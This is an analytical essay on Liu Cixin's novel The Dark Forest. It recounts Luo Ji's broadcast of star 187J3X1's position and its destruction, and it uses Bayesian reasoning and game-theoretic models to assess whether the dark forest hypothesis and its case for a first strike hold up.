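# Luo Ji's Curse on Star 187J3X1: A Fictional Test of the Dark Forest Hypothesis

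## The broadcast and the destruction of the star

*The Dark Forest* is a science fiction novel that the Chinese writer Liu Cixin published in 2008 and Joel Martinsen translated into English in 2015. In it, a sociologist named Luo Ji arranges a radio broadcast to the galaxy giving the position of a distant star, 187J3X1. Almost two hundred years later, he learns that the star has been destroyed. He takes this as proof of what readers now call the dark forest hypothesis, which holds that civilizations stay hidden because another civilization will probably destroy any whose position becomes known. Luo Ji calls the broadcast a "spell" in Martinsen's translation, but many readers call it a "curse".

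Luo Ji's hypothesis is one answer to the Fermi paradox, the tension between reasons to expect many alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. He proposes that these civilizations exist but keep quiet. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

### The invasion and the Wallfacers

Luo Ji makes the broadcast because Earth is about to lose a war with the Trisolarans, aliens from a nearby system with three suns. They have sent a fleet to take the planet. The novel dates events by the Crisis Era, which counts the years since humanity learned of the invasion. In Year 3, the fleet is 4.21 light-years away and about four centuries from arrival, according to *Year 3, Crisis Era*, an extract published by Macmillan. That is an average speed of roughly one per cent of the speed of light.

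Four centuries might be long enough for humanity to catch up with the invaders, so the Trisolarans have sent sophons to prevent this. These intelligent machines, each the size of a subatomic particle, spoil physics experiments on Earth and report everything that people say or write. Sophons cannot read thoughts, though, and the Trisolarans have little experience with hidden ones. Their brains display what they are thinking, so thinking and speaking are the same act for them and lying is unfamiliar.

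The United Nations bases its defence on that gap. It names four Wallfacers, who each receive vast resources and don't have to explain their plans to anyone. Three are eminent statesmen and scientists. The fourth is Luo Ji, who moved from astronomy to sociology because it looked easier. His only apparent qualification is that the Trisolarans want him dead. He tries to refuse the post, then uses its privileges to live on a country estate with his wife and daughter. In Year 8 the UN puts his family into hibernation, an artificial sleep that can last for centuries, until the Doomsday Battle with the Trisolaran fleet. If Luo Ji wants to see them safe, he has to find a strategy, and his only starting point is an old conversation.

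### Two axioms and two concepts

The conversation takes place in a cemetery, at the grave of a woman Luo Ji knew at school. The woman's mother, Ye Wenjie, is the astrophysicist who first made contact with the Trisolarans. She suggests that Luo Ji take up "cosmic sociology", the study of how civilizations behave toward one another. In the prologue to *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015), Ye supposes that civilizations are about as numerous as the stars we can detect, and so far apart that a theorist can ignore their internal complexity and treat them as points. Luo Ji objects that nobody could do surveys or experiments in this field. Ye agrees, and says that it will have to be pure theory, built up from axioms like Euclid's geometry.

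Ye gives Luo Ji two axioms. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization". The second is that civilizations keep growing and expanding while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She adds that he will need two more concepts to derive a picture of cosmic society from these axioms, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but she leaves him to work out what they mean.

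A chain of suspicion is a regress of doubt between two parties who cannot check each other's intentions. Civilization A does not know whether B is benevolent, whether B believes that A is benevolent, what B believes about A's beliefs, and so on without end. Good intentions on both sides do not stop the regress, because each must still allow for the other's fear. In a passage from the novel quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *The Dark Forest*, Luo Ji says that on Earth the chain runs only "a level or two" before people talk their way out of it. They belong to one species, share much of their culture and live close together. A question and its answer take a century to travel between two stars 50 light-years apart.

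A technological explosion is a sudden leap in ability that can turn a weak civilization into a threat before other civilizations learn of the leap. In the novel, for example, humanity has no real space fleet in Year 8 but more than a thousand warships by Year 205. Astronomers 197 light-years away, looking at Earth in Year 205, would still see the harmless world of Year 8.

Luo Ji argues that every civilization wants above all to survive, and that every civilization expands while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed, so any two may one day come into conflict. Neither can establish that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. Even a weak civilization may become a threat, because it may not stay weak. He concludes that the only safe course for a civilization that discovers another is to destroy it before it can do the same, and that a civilization nobody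 has discovered has every reason to stay hidden. Luo Ji compares the universe to a forest at night, full of armed hunters who try not to make a sound. LitCharts' *The Dark Forest*, another study guide, quotes his speech, in which a hunter who finds any other life, even "a delicate infant", can only open fire. Luo Ji adds that this explains the Fermi paradox.

### How the broadcast works

Luo Ji realizes all this one night in Year 8, as the ice gives way under him on the frozen lake beside his house. He climbs out terrified of the stars and asks for a home deep underground. He also now has an experiment, which Ye thought the subject would never have. If the reasoning is right, publishing a star's position should bring about its destruction.

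To choose a star, Luo Ji sends for an astronomer, Dr. Ringier, who makes a map locating 187J3X1. Nobody suspects that its planets have life, so the test is not expected to kill anyone. Both study guides place the star about 50 light-years away. Internet-in-a-Box's *The Dark Forest*, an offline copy of an older encyclopedia article, gives 49.5, which is probably the unrounded figure.

Luo Ji must also tell strangers which star he means. Human catalogue numbers, light-years and coordinates measured from Earth are useless to them, but the pattern a star makes with its neighbours can identify it, because every astronomer in the galaxy sees the same stars. A second message that Luo Ji prepares later gives a star's position relative to the 29 stars around it. A map of these thirty stars takes ninety coordinates. Seven depend on the map-maker's conventions: three for the origin, three for the orientation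 and one for the unit of length. The other 83 describe the shape of the pattern and are the same for everybody. Even if a receiver could read each of them only to one part in ten, there would be about 10<sup>83</sup> distinguishable patterns, against a few hundred billion stars in the galaxy, so a chance match is effectively impossible. The receiver searches its own charts for a star whose neighbours form that shape. The stars drift, but at a typical 30 kilometres a second a star takes about 10,000 years to cover one light-year, so the map stays good for much longer than the story requires.

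Such a map reveals much less about its sender. A listener who picks up one radio signal learns the direction it came from but not the distance to the transmitter.

No transmitter on Earth is powerful enough to be heard across interstellar distances in every direction at once. Liu solved this in the previous novel, *The Three-Body Problem*, where Ye Wenjie discovers that the Sun amplifies radio signals. If a signal reaches the Sun above a certain strength, the Sun sends it out enormously stronger, and it spreads through the galaxy. The real Sun does not do this. The amplification is the one piece of invented physics on which the whole experiment depends, and the Trisolarans eventually attack it.

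Luo Ji needs official consent to use the Sun this way, so he must go before the Planetary Defense Council, the UN body that oversees the Wallfacers. He appears by video from his bunker and tells the members that he wants to reveal the position of 187J3X1 to the universe and see what happens. When someone asks what this is for, the chair points out that a Wallfacer need not answer, but Luo Ji replies, "It's a spell." He says it is aimed at the star's planets but could also work on the star itself. He does not know what the effect will be, only that it will be catastrophic. He will hibernate until it shows, which he expects to take about a hundred years, and if the spell works, its real use will come at the Doomsday Battle. He says nothing about axioms, hunters or forests, because the Trisolarans hear everything the council hears.

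His estimate of a hundred years is the shortest wait that physics allows. The signal has to reach some civilization, that civilization's weapon has to reach the star, and the light of the explosion has to come back to Earth. The star is 50 light-years away, so if nothing travels faster than light, the first two steps together take at least 50 years and the last takes 50 more.

Luo Ji nearly dies without seeing the result. Before the hearing, the Trisolarans had ordered their human followers, the Earth-Trisolaris Organization, to try again to kill him. The day after the hearing, he falls ill with an influenza engineered to attack only him. His doctors cannot cure it and rush him into hibernation. SuperSummary has the message go out through the Sun after he enters hibernation, while LitCharts' *The Dark Forest Summary* has Luo Ji send it first. Either way, both events happen in Year 8.

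### From Year 8 to Year 205

| Crisis Era | Event |
|---|---|
| Year 8 | Luo Ji announces the spell and enters hibernation; the message goes out through the Sun |
| Year 12 | Astronomers see that the Trisolaran fleet has launched fast probes |
| Year 205 | Luo Ji wakes; officials end the Wallfacer Project |
| Year 205 | The first probe destroys Earth's fleet; surviving ships attack one another |
| Year 205 | The probe blocks the Sun; news comes that 187J3X1 is gone; Luo Ji explains his theory to Shi Qiang |

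The study guides also give a gap of 185 years before Luo Ji wakes, but that is counted from Year 20, when the preceding chapter takes place. Luo Ji sleeps for about 197 years.

The sighting in Year 12 is the first hint that the spell matters. When Ringier and an American general, Fitzroy, trace the launch of the probes back to the time of Luo Ji's hearing, Fitzroy says only "God". The dates fit because the Trisolarans learned of the hearing at once through their sophons, while light from their fleet, still some four light-years away, took about four years to reach Earth.

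By the time Luo Ji wakes, hardly anyone remembers why this was frightening. Humanity has survived the Great Ravine, half a century of famine and collapse that cut the population from 8.3 billion to 3.5 billion, and now has underground cities and warships that it believes are better than the enemy's. According to SuperSummary, officials at a final hearing note that the "cursed star" is still there and vote to close the Wallfacer Project. The chair adds that Luo Ji squandered public money. Luo Ji does not object, and when Shi Qiang, the policeman who once ran his security, asks about the spell, Luo Ji attributes it to paranoia.

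The confidence lasts until the first probe arrives, a smooth, mirror-bright droplet whose beauty people mistake for a peace offering. The combined fleet goes out to meet it in a tight rectangular formation. The droplet's material is held together by the strong interaction, the force that binds atomic nuclei, and no human weapon can scratch it. It rams through the ships' fuel tanks one after another, destroying a hundred ships in the first two minutes and nearly the whole fleet in less than an hour, though two ships escape.

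Luo Ji finds what he regards as his first confirmation in the fate of the two ships that escaped the droplet and a separate group of five that had already left the solar system. The five crews find they lack the fuel and spare parts to keep everyone alive on the way to another star. The officers of one ship, *Natural Selection*, think about killing the other crews and taking what they need, then realize that the others may be thinking about it too, and may be wondering the same about them. The officers themselves use the term "chain of suspicion," according to LitCharts. They decide to strike, but a bomb from another ship kills them seconds before they can. Only one of the five ships survives. On the far side of the solar system, one of the two ships that escaped the droplet destroys the other.

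Luo Ji is almost alone on Earth in welcoming the news of the Battle of Darkness, because it is what his theory predicts. But the battle is weak evidence about aliens, because every crew was human and stranded with a fixed supply of fuel, and they all knew exactly where the others were.

The droplet heads for Earth. Luo Ji assumes that it is coming for him and drives out onto an empty plain so that nobody else will die. It stops overhead but does not attack him. It beams electromagnetic waves at the Sun, which jam the Sun's amplifying effect, so humanity can no longer broadcast to the stars. Luo Ji goes back to find Shi Qiang and runs into a crowd that hails him as a saviour because astronomers have found that 187J3X1 no longer exists.

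Nobody in the novel sees who destroyed the star, but the dates limit how far away the attacker could have been. About 197 years separate the broadcast from the news. The light of the explosion took 50 of those years to arrive, which leaves 147 for the signal to reach the attacker and the weapon to reach the star. Unless the attacker can travel faster than light, the weapon must have set out from within about 100 light-years of the Sun, which is close on the scale of the galaxy.

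It is less certain what weapon destroyed the star. Readers often describe a projectile moving at almost the speed of light, called a "photoid" in the sequel, *Death's End*, where one hits the Trisolarans' sun. The study guides report the loss of 187J3X1 without mentioning a weapon, so the projectile is best treated as a possibility. Identifying the weapon would be useful because SuperSummary's guide to *Death's End* describes many people who later attributed the star's destruction to coincidence.

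Luo Ji has no such doubts. That night he walks into the desert with Shi Qiang and for the first time tells someone the whole theory, from Ye's axioms to the hunters in the forest. The broadcast contained a star's position and no threat, and the star had no known inhabitants. Someone still received it and found it easier to destroy the star than to go and look. Luo Ji concludes that the same will happen to any star whose position he makes public, including the Trisolarans' own.

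## What one destroyed star proves, and why it was enough for a threat

Luo Ji tells Shi Qiang that the loss of 187J3X1 confirms his picture of the universe as a forest full of hunters. That picture combines three claims. The most modest is that at least one listener destroys stars whose positions it learns. The other two are that most civilizations hide because they fear this, and that striking is the rational course for every civilization that finds another. The lost star is very strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence about how other civilizations behave, or why.

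### A hunter or a coincidence

The obvious rival explanation is that the star happened to blow up by itself while Luo Ji was asleep. Bayes' theorem gives a way to weigh the two explanations. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by how many times more likely the evidence is if that claim is true than if its rival is.

Suppose, for illustration, that before the broadcast a cautious astronomer put the chance of a hunter within range at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that such a hunter would certainly strike, and that the chance of a natural disaster destroying the star in that period was one in a million. The star's destruction is then a million times more likely if there is a hunter within range than if there is not. Once the star is destroyed, the odds become 1,000,000 to 99, or about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a hunter. Even if hunters act on only one announcement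 in ten, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

One in a million overstates the probability that the star exploded by chance. Perhaps two stars explode as supernovae in the Milky Way each century, out of at least a hundred billion, so a random star has less than one chance in thirty billion of exploding within 150 years. Luo Ji also named his star in advance, in front of a UN council. A coincidence would have been easier to find if someone had searched the whole sky for a destroyed star afterwards and then looked for an old message to connect it with.

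### One hunter or many

The same evidence shows very little about how many hunters there are. Suppose a hundred civilizations are close enough to respond in time, and each hunter among them has a 90 per cent chance of acting on an announcement. The star's chance of being destroyed is 90 per cent if only one of the hundred is a hunter, and almost exactly 100 per cent if all of them are. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the probability that there are a hundred hunters at just under 53 per cent.

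Noahpinion's blog essay *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* contrasts Liu, who has all intelligent life struggling against all other life, with earlier science fiction writers such as David Brin, whose aliens hide from one or more killers. The destruction of 187J3X1 is consistent with both versions.

The delay is more informative. Earth could have seen a result as early as about Year 108. When officials remarked at the final Wallfacer hearing that the star was still there, they were relying on light that had left it half a century before. Fandom, a fan-written wiki on the novels, puts the strike itself in about Year 154, or 146 years after the broadcast. Unless the hunter can outrun light, that delay limits the launch site to a slightly stretched sphere around the Sun and the star, a region containing roughly 5,000 stars.

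The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so a lone hunter that never left its home planet would be very unlikely to live near 187J3X1. The star's destruction therefore means that either hunters are fairly common or one of them has spread its weapons widely.

On the other hand, 146 years is rather long for a galaxy in which everybody hunts. Ye supposed that civilizations are about as numerous as stars, and a typical star in this part of the galaxy has about a dozen others within 10 light-years. If one of those neighbours had been a hunter with a weapon that travelled near the speed of light, it would have received the signal within 60 years and hit the star within another ten. The actual strike took twice as long. The simplest reading is that most of the neighbours were not hunters or did not exist, though they may have had slow weapons, feared giving themselves away, or left the strike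 to someone else.

Readers of *Death's End* learn that there is more than one hunter, which Luo Ji does not know in Year 205. According to TV Tropes, another fan wiki, an alien called Singer decides to destroy Trisolaris, finds that someone else already has, and cannot trace who did it.

He also knows nothing about the hunter's reasons. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a paper on whether to attack a newly located neighbour, distinguishes agents that want only to survive from "hostiles", which value the damage they do, and assumes that only the agent itself knows its type. Either type could have destroyed 187J3X1, and so could an automatic weapon whose makers died out long ago. Only an agent that struck in order to survive would be following Luo Ji's reasoning, and even then it might have reasoned badly. Dam also assumes that no agent can know that its list of the others is complete.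 Luo Ji's list contains the Trisolarans and one unidentified attacker, and he does not know how many civilizations received his message and did nothing.

The claim that most civilizations hide has some indirect support. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online essay that rebuilds Liu's argument as mathematics, finds that hiding is the better choice if some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough. Justifying a first strike takes more assumptions. One hostile civilization may therefore give all the others a reason to hide. But this isn't evidence that any of them are hiding, because the sky would look the same if there were hardly any civilizations.

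### The design of the experiment

Luo Ji ran a single trial, which is a poor basis for estimating how often an announcement leads to a strike. For someone who starts with no idea of the rate and then sees one strike in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of two-thirds for the probability that the next announcement brings a strike. If Luo Ji had announced a dozen stars in different directions, he would have had a much better estimate, and the delays would have shown roughly where the strikes were coming from, but he would also have put a dozen systems at risk.

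He had no control star either, meaning a similar star that he deliberately left unannounced. But thousands of nearby stars served the purpose, and nothing in the story suggests that any of them vanished.

A more serious limit is that Luo Ji revealed another star's position rather than Earth's. The experiment shows how at least one listener treats a star that someone else points out, but not how listeners treat the sender. Earth sent the message, and nobody struck it in the next two centuries. Hunters might ignore senders, or they might only have been unable to locate this one.

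### The threat

None of these gaps seriously weakens Luo Ji's use of his result. To threaten the Trisolarans, he needs only one hunter within range and a way to contact it.

The droplet is jamming the Sun, so Luo Ji can no longer use his old method. The UN revives the Wallfacer Project with him as its only Wallfacer, and he joins the Snow Project, which uses nuclear bombs to spread dust clouds in space so that astronomers can track the Trisolaran fleet. He works on it for three years, while the public comes to see him as a fraud. In Year 208, he walks to the cemetery where he once met Ye, digs himself a grave, points a pistol at his chest and asks to speak to the Trisolarans.

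The sophons reply in text. Luo Ji tells them he has arranged the bombs so that exploding them will broadcast a position. Their dust will make the Sun flicker as seen from other stars, and the pattern will carry a map. Jamming the Sun's radio amplification does not prevent this. He is wearing a device that sends a signal to the bombs, and they will go off if he dies.

According to LitCharts, the broadcast would reveal the position of the fleet. SuperSummary and Whitman Cobb (2021), in the US military journal article *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, instead give the target as Trisolaris. Their version makes better sense, because a fleet would have moved on long before a weapon could arrive. The broadcast would also doom Earth, since anyone who saw the message would also see which star was flickering. The Trisolarans give in, call off their probes and turn their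 fleet away.

Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, include a "deterrence game" among their formal models of the novels, but a single inequality is enough to show why the threat works. Suppose that conquering Earth is worth V to the Trisolarans and that the destruction of their world would cost them L. Let c be the probability that Luo Ji carries out his threat if they invade, and s the probability that a strike follows the broadcast. An invasion then ends in destruction with probability cs and in conquest with probability 1 − cs. If staying away neither gains nor costs them anything, they stay away when

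csL > (1 − cs)V,

which is the same as cs > V/(V + L). If destruction is ten times as bad as conquest is good, L = 10V and cs has to exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The number of hunters, the habits of other civilizations and the rationality of striking matter here only if they change s, and a single reliable hunter can bring s close to 1. Exposing Earth strengthens the threat because a strike would also deprive the Trisolarans of the planet they came for.

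The star's destruction strengthened the threat by raising s. If the Trisolarans had used the astronomer's estimate of 1 per cent for s, no amount of resolve would have stopped them, since even a certain broadcast would have made cs only 1 per cent. Laplace's rule puts s at two-thirds after one successful trial, so c has to exceed only about 14 per cent.

But the Trisolarans' own estimate of s is the one that matters, and it was probably already high. They were trying to kill Luo Ji before he made the first broadcast, and they launched their fast probes around the time he announced it. For them, the star's destruction may have raised c more than s. Whitman Cobb argues that they believe Luo Ji will act because they know he understands what the universe is like. Had the star survived, they could have thought he doubted his own threat.

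The threat also depends on Luo Ji's readiness to die. Carrying it out would kill everyone he wants to save, including his wife and daughter, so he would have little reason to do it once an invasion had begun. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness. Luo Ji deals with it by making his death trigger the broadcast automatically, then standing in front of his own grave with a gun.

Unlike a nuclear power, Luo Ji has no weapon that can reach the enemy's home. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on interstellar deterrence, argues that any civilization with reason to fear another also has reason to fear its retaliation. Luo Ji cannot retaliate himself, so he relies on an unknown civilization to do it for him.

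### The collapse

The truce lasts for 62 years. The Trisolarans teach humans science and learn from their art. Luo Ji becomes the first Swordholder, the one person who can order the broadcast. Three antennas on Earth and a ship called *Gravity* can now send it using gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. The public grows to hate him and accuses him of "mundicide", the killing of a world, because 187J3X1 may have had inhabited planets.

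Carrying out the threat requires a willing Swordholder and equipment that survives long enough to use. By Year 62 of the truce, both look doubtful. According to SuperSummary, droplets could reach the antennas so fast that the Swordholder would have only about ten minutes to decide. More ships like *Gravity* would have allowed more time, but they were very expensive, and people feared that a rogue crew might broadcast Earth's position.

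The public then replaces Luo Ji with Cheng Xin, an engineer from the early twenty-first century whom people admire for her kindness. Whitman Cobb points out that the qualities that make Cheng Xin popular also make her threat less credible. The Trisolarans had hoped for her election and planned to attack as soon as she took over. Moments after she takes the switch, six droplets head for Earth at full speed. She cannot bring herself to end human history and throws the switch away, and the droplets destroy all three antennas. The Trisolarans attacked because c had fallen, not because they had any new reason to doubt that a broadcast would bring a strike.

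The Trisolarans are right about Cheng Xin but still lose. The droplets they send against *Gravity* fail, and its crew joins forces with the crew of *Blue Space*, a survivor of the Battle of Darkness. When the two crews learn that Earth has lost its antennas, they vote by a two-thirds majority to broadcast Trisolaris's position. The Trisolarans abandon the invasion when the news arrives.

### The second trial

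The crews have now repeated Luo Ji's experiment on a system that everyone knows is inhabited. While Earth waits for the result, many people stop believing in hunters. According to SuperSummary, they think that the loss of 187J3X1 was a coincidence and that the Trisolarans' terror of the dark forest proves nothing.

The doubters' appeal to coincidence is weak. If the chance of a natural disaster was one in a million, only someone who had put the chance of a hunter even lower could still think coincidence more likely. The doubters have a stronger objection to treating the Trisolarans' terror as evidence, because that terror is only as well founded as the evidence behind it. The Trisolarans had found many regions near their system where sophons lose contact and never return, and they suspected that intelligent beings had made them. Even if they were right, the ability to disable sophons doesn't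 show that those beings routinely destroy stars.

In Year 7 of the Broadcast Era, which begins when the invasion ends, a bright blue light appears in the night sky from a photoid's strike on one of Trisolaris's suns. SuperSummary and Fandom both put the strike three years and ten months after the broadcast, which is consistent with the other dates. Fandom dates the broadcast to November 2270, which puts the strike in September 2274. Light from Trisolaris takes a little over four years to reach Earth, so the flash should arrive around the end of 2278. Fandom starts the Broadcast Era in 2272, which makes 2278 its seventh year.

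The signal and the photoid together took less than four years, so the photoid must have started less than four light-years from Trisolaris. The Sun, the nearest neighbouring star, is further away than that. People in the novel conclude that a passing ship fired the photoid, and that an attack on Earth could therefore come from anywhere with almost no notice. Humanity later places 35 observation units around the solar system to watch for photoids, but they can warn only of distant launches.

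The second star's destruction effectively rules out coincidence, since two unrelated natural disasters at one in a million each would have a one-in-a-trillion chance. Laplace's estimate that the next announced star will be destroyed rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. But a single civilization with enough ships could have destroyed both stars, so the second trial mostly strengthens the claim that was already strong, although SuperSummary describes it as incontrovertible proof of the dark forest theory.

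The strike on Trisolaris may even count against the idea that reason requires a strike on everyone. Sophon, the Trisolarans' android ambassador, suggests that it came so quickly because Trisolaris looked advanced enough to be dangerous. Luo Ji infers that hunters might spare a civilization that could show it was harmless, but Earth never manages to do so. About 130 years after the broadcast, by Fandom's dates, Singer connects the broadcast with Earth and helps destroy the solar system.

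## Does it follow that a civilization should strike first?

The hunter that destroyed 187J3X1 may have reasoned exactly as Luo Ji does and still have been wrong. Set out in full, his argument for striking first needs six premises:

1. Every civilization puts its own survival first.
2. Civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed, so any two may come into conflict.
3. Civilizations cannot verify each other's intentions across interstellar distances.
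4. A weak civilization can leap ahead before a stronger one finds out.
5. Strikes are cheap and usually succeed.
6. The striker stays hidden, so nobody punishes it.

The conclusion is that a civilization should destroy any other it locates. Ye's axioms supply only the premises about survival and growth, and Changkun Ou shows in *Dark Forest Theory* that these are not enough. Suppose two civilizations put survival first and share a finite universe, but every strike fails. A strike then only wastes resources, so neither side has a reason to launch one. Peace is also possible if they can check each other's intentions, if somebody punishes aggressors, or if they live close enough to interact often.

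### Survival and scarcity

Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, calls cosmic sociology an interstellar version of neorealism, a theory of how states behave. Neorealists hold that states want above all to survive, can never be sure of one another's intentions, and behave alike whatever their internal politics, because no authority stands above them. Luo Ji likewise says of civilizations that "they're all identical".

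But neorealists do not conclude that every state should destroy every other. Zhang notes that Kenneth Waltz, a leading neorealist, thought mutual deterrence could keep the peace. The counterargument is that space makes the danger worse. Zhang describes the dark forest as an extreme form of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.

Zhang complains that the trilogy offers only two options, a morality that leads to extinction and a ruthlessness that ensures survival. Liu had imagined another in an earlier story, *The Village Teacher*, where aliens test what a planet's inhabitants know before deciding whether to spare it. A defender of the survival axiom can answer that civilizations with other priorities tend to die out. Dam similarly argues that survival is the only aim one can assume of agents that have survived. But a civilization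 that puts survival first also has to worry about its own strike going wrong.

Scarcity is a weaker motive for striking first than it seems. Janne Korhonen argues in *MAD with Aliens?* that a civilization able to cross interstellar space must already know how to live on recycled materials, and that empty systems, asteroids and gas giants are safer sources than somebody else's planet. Continued growth would eventually use up any supply. At 1 per cent a year, a civilization that has exhausted one star system would need a hundred billion of them in about 2,500 years. But seizing a neighbour's system would sustain that growth for only 70 years, and a strike that destroys the star may waste much of what the system contains. Ou's model of the decision to strike does not use the growth axiom.

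### Suspicion and sudden growth

A hostile civilization can promise peace as easily as a friendly one, so a promise doesn't show which kind made it. Destroying weapons or giving away valuable technology is harder to fake. Ou points out that such a signal works if a friendly civilization would accept the loss to win trust and a hostile one would not.

Someone 50 light-years away would still have to confirm that the weapons were gone, which Korhonen thinks might take a physical visit. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that the two sides would understand each other. They argue that words get their meaning from their use in a context, so learning an unknown language takes interaction, not just an exchange of signals. They warn that the silence could lead both sides into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks because it fears that the other will. They base this on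 a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to attack or hold back. According to Dam, though, they add that it might be premature to conclude that humanity ought to strike first.

Two civilizations might also keep the peace by threatening to answer any attack with attacks in every later round. Suppose each round is worth 3 to a civilization if both hold back, 4 if it alone attacks, and 1 if both attack. By Ou's formula, the threat works if each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If rounds are a century apart, each side must discount the future by no more than about 1.1 per cent a year. Patient civilizations could meet that condition, but the calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate.

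The possibility of a technological explosion makes the decision urgent. Korhonen recounts a similar argument from 1954, when a US military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. If war was inevitable and would only get worse with time, it seemed better to fight early. The United States did not carry out the plan, partly for moral and political reasons and partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through.

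A technological explosion also makes a first strike less reliable, because the target keeps developing while its signal and then the weapon travel. Korhonen estimates that a million civilizations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart, so at least 400 years would pass between sending the signal and the weapon arriving. A civilization that can leap ahead in that time may have defences or distant colonies before the weapon reaches it. Waiting would give the target even longer, but that is a reason to strike only if the strike still has a good chance of success.

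### When striking is the safer bet

A weapon that could devastate a planet might be fairly small. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half the world's nuclear stockpile. Destroying a star is far harder. Even at 99 per cent of the speed of light, that tonne would carry only as much energy as the Sun radiates in about 1.5 microseconds.

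Ou works out how reliable a strike has to be. Two civilizations have located each other, and each can strike or wait. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds, K its cost, M the loss from extinction, and r the chance that the other side strikes. A civilization that waits has an expected loss of rqM. One that strikes pays K and, if it fails, faces a return strike that also succeeds with probability q, so its expected loss is (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better when r is greater than

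r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

If extinction is bad enough, M is very large and the last term of this threshold becomes negligible, but 1 − q remains because both choices carry a risk of extinction. A civilization that cares only about survival should still wait if r is below 1 − q.

Some civilizations will strike whatever anyone else does. Ou writes π for the chance that the other side is one of these, and includes civilizations that may become a deadly threat before anyone can check. Ou acknowledges that this assumes every civilization that becomes able to destroy another is willing to do it. In the table, π is 5 per cent and K is 1 per cent of M. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

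| Chance that a strike succeeds (q) | Threshold (r*) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | Striking is the only equilibrium |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Both are equilibria; striking is risk-dominant |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | Both are equilibria; restraint is risk-dominant |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | Restraint is the only equilibrium |

At q = 0.9, if only the dangerous 5 per cent strike, the expected loss is 0.045M from waiting and 0.10M from striking, so peaceful civilizations do better by waiting. But if one of them thinks a peaceful neighbour is as likely to strike as to wait, r rises to 0.525 and its expected loss from waiting rises to 0.47M, well above the 0.10M from striking. At q = 0.3, the same doubt gives an expected loss of 0.16M from waiting and 0.22M from striking, so waiting is still better. Under this doubt, striking becomes the better choice when the success rate exceeds about one half. Ou proves that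 two civilizations with slightly inexact estimates of q will settle on the risk-dominant choice, even though both would be better off waiting.

The threshold also allows the chain of suspicion to stop. Suppose that q = 0.9 and a civilization starts by putting the chance of attack at 5 per cent. It then wonders whether a peaceful neighbour might attack out of fear. The neighbour also puts the chance at 5 per cent, below its threshold of 11 per cent, so it would wait. Further rounds of suspicion therefore don't raise the first civilization's estimate.

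Fear leads every peaceful civilization to strike only if enough of them would strike at the slightest fear. If 5 per cent would, the chance of attack rises to just under 10 per cent and stays there. If 10 per cent would, it rises to 14.5 per cent, which is above the threshold at which the others would strike, so they all do. Ou originally argued that any fear would grow to certainty, and corrected this in September 2026. The earlier version had in effect assumed that peaceful civilizations' thresholds for striking were spread across every level of fear, from almost none to near-certainty.

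Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, reach a more pessimistic result with simulated civilizations that reason about one another's reasoning. But in their model, an attack on a weaker civilization always succeeds and arrives instantly at any distance. With q = 1, Ou's threshold falls to K/M, so very little fear is enough to justify striking first.

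Hiding is much easier to justify than striking. A civilization that others have detected faces at least a πq chance of destruction, which is 1.5 per cent at q = 0.3. If broadcasting makes detection ten percentage points more likely, it adds about 0.15 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Hiding is better if that added risk, multiplied by M, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of staying quiet. This holds for a large enough M, even if most strikes fail.

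Ou also simulated populations of civilizations, with mixed results for striking. In one simulation, new civilizations copied the strategies of survivors. Silence spread whenever some civilizations were hostile, but striking fell to 2 per cent or less, even when 70 per cent of strikes succeeded. A civilization that found another had usually not been found itself, so most strikes hit a civilization that posed no immediate danger, and each strike risked exposing the striker.

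A second simulation came closer to Liu's forest by letting civilizations grow at different rates and decide for themselves when to strike. Peaceful ones attacked 68 per cent of those they found with no more than a fifth of their own capability, but only 1 per cent of their equals. Such frequent attacks depended on a strike using very little of M. Peaceful civilizations attacked 36 per cent of all those they found when a strike used 0.05 per cent of M, but about 1 per cent when it used 5 per cent.

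### Other eyes in the forest

Noah Smith of Noahpinion doubts that the forest is dark, because interstellar space is nearly transparent. Smith calculates that seeing details a centimetre across on a world ten light-years away would take a telescope array the size of Saturn's orbit, but large structures and machines that use a lot of energy should be much easier to spot. The most advanced civilizations could therefore inspect every star and destroy whatever they found, without waiting for anyone to broadcast. They have not destroyed Earth in the novel, and Smith suspects that Liu just assumed powerful telescopes don't exist. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that hunters see many inhabited planets and strike only those that look dangerous. That would explain Earth's survival, but the defender would have to give up the rule that a civilization should destroy every other it locates.

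Good telescopes would expose attackers too. Korhonen argues that civilizations the attacker has never detected, including its victim's colonies, might see the attack and remove the attacker. In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), which Dam quotes, Chao Yu draws the same lesson from Liu's metaphor, warning that "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter". Yu concludes that a civilization that discovers another should avoid contact and leave it alone.

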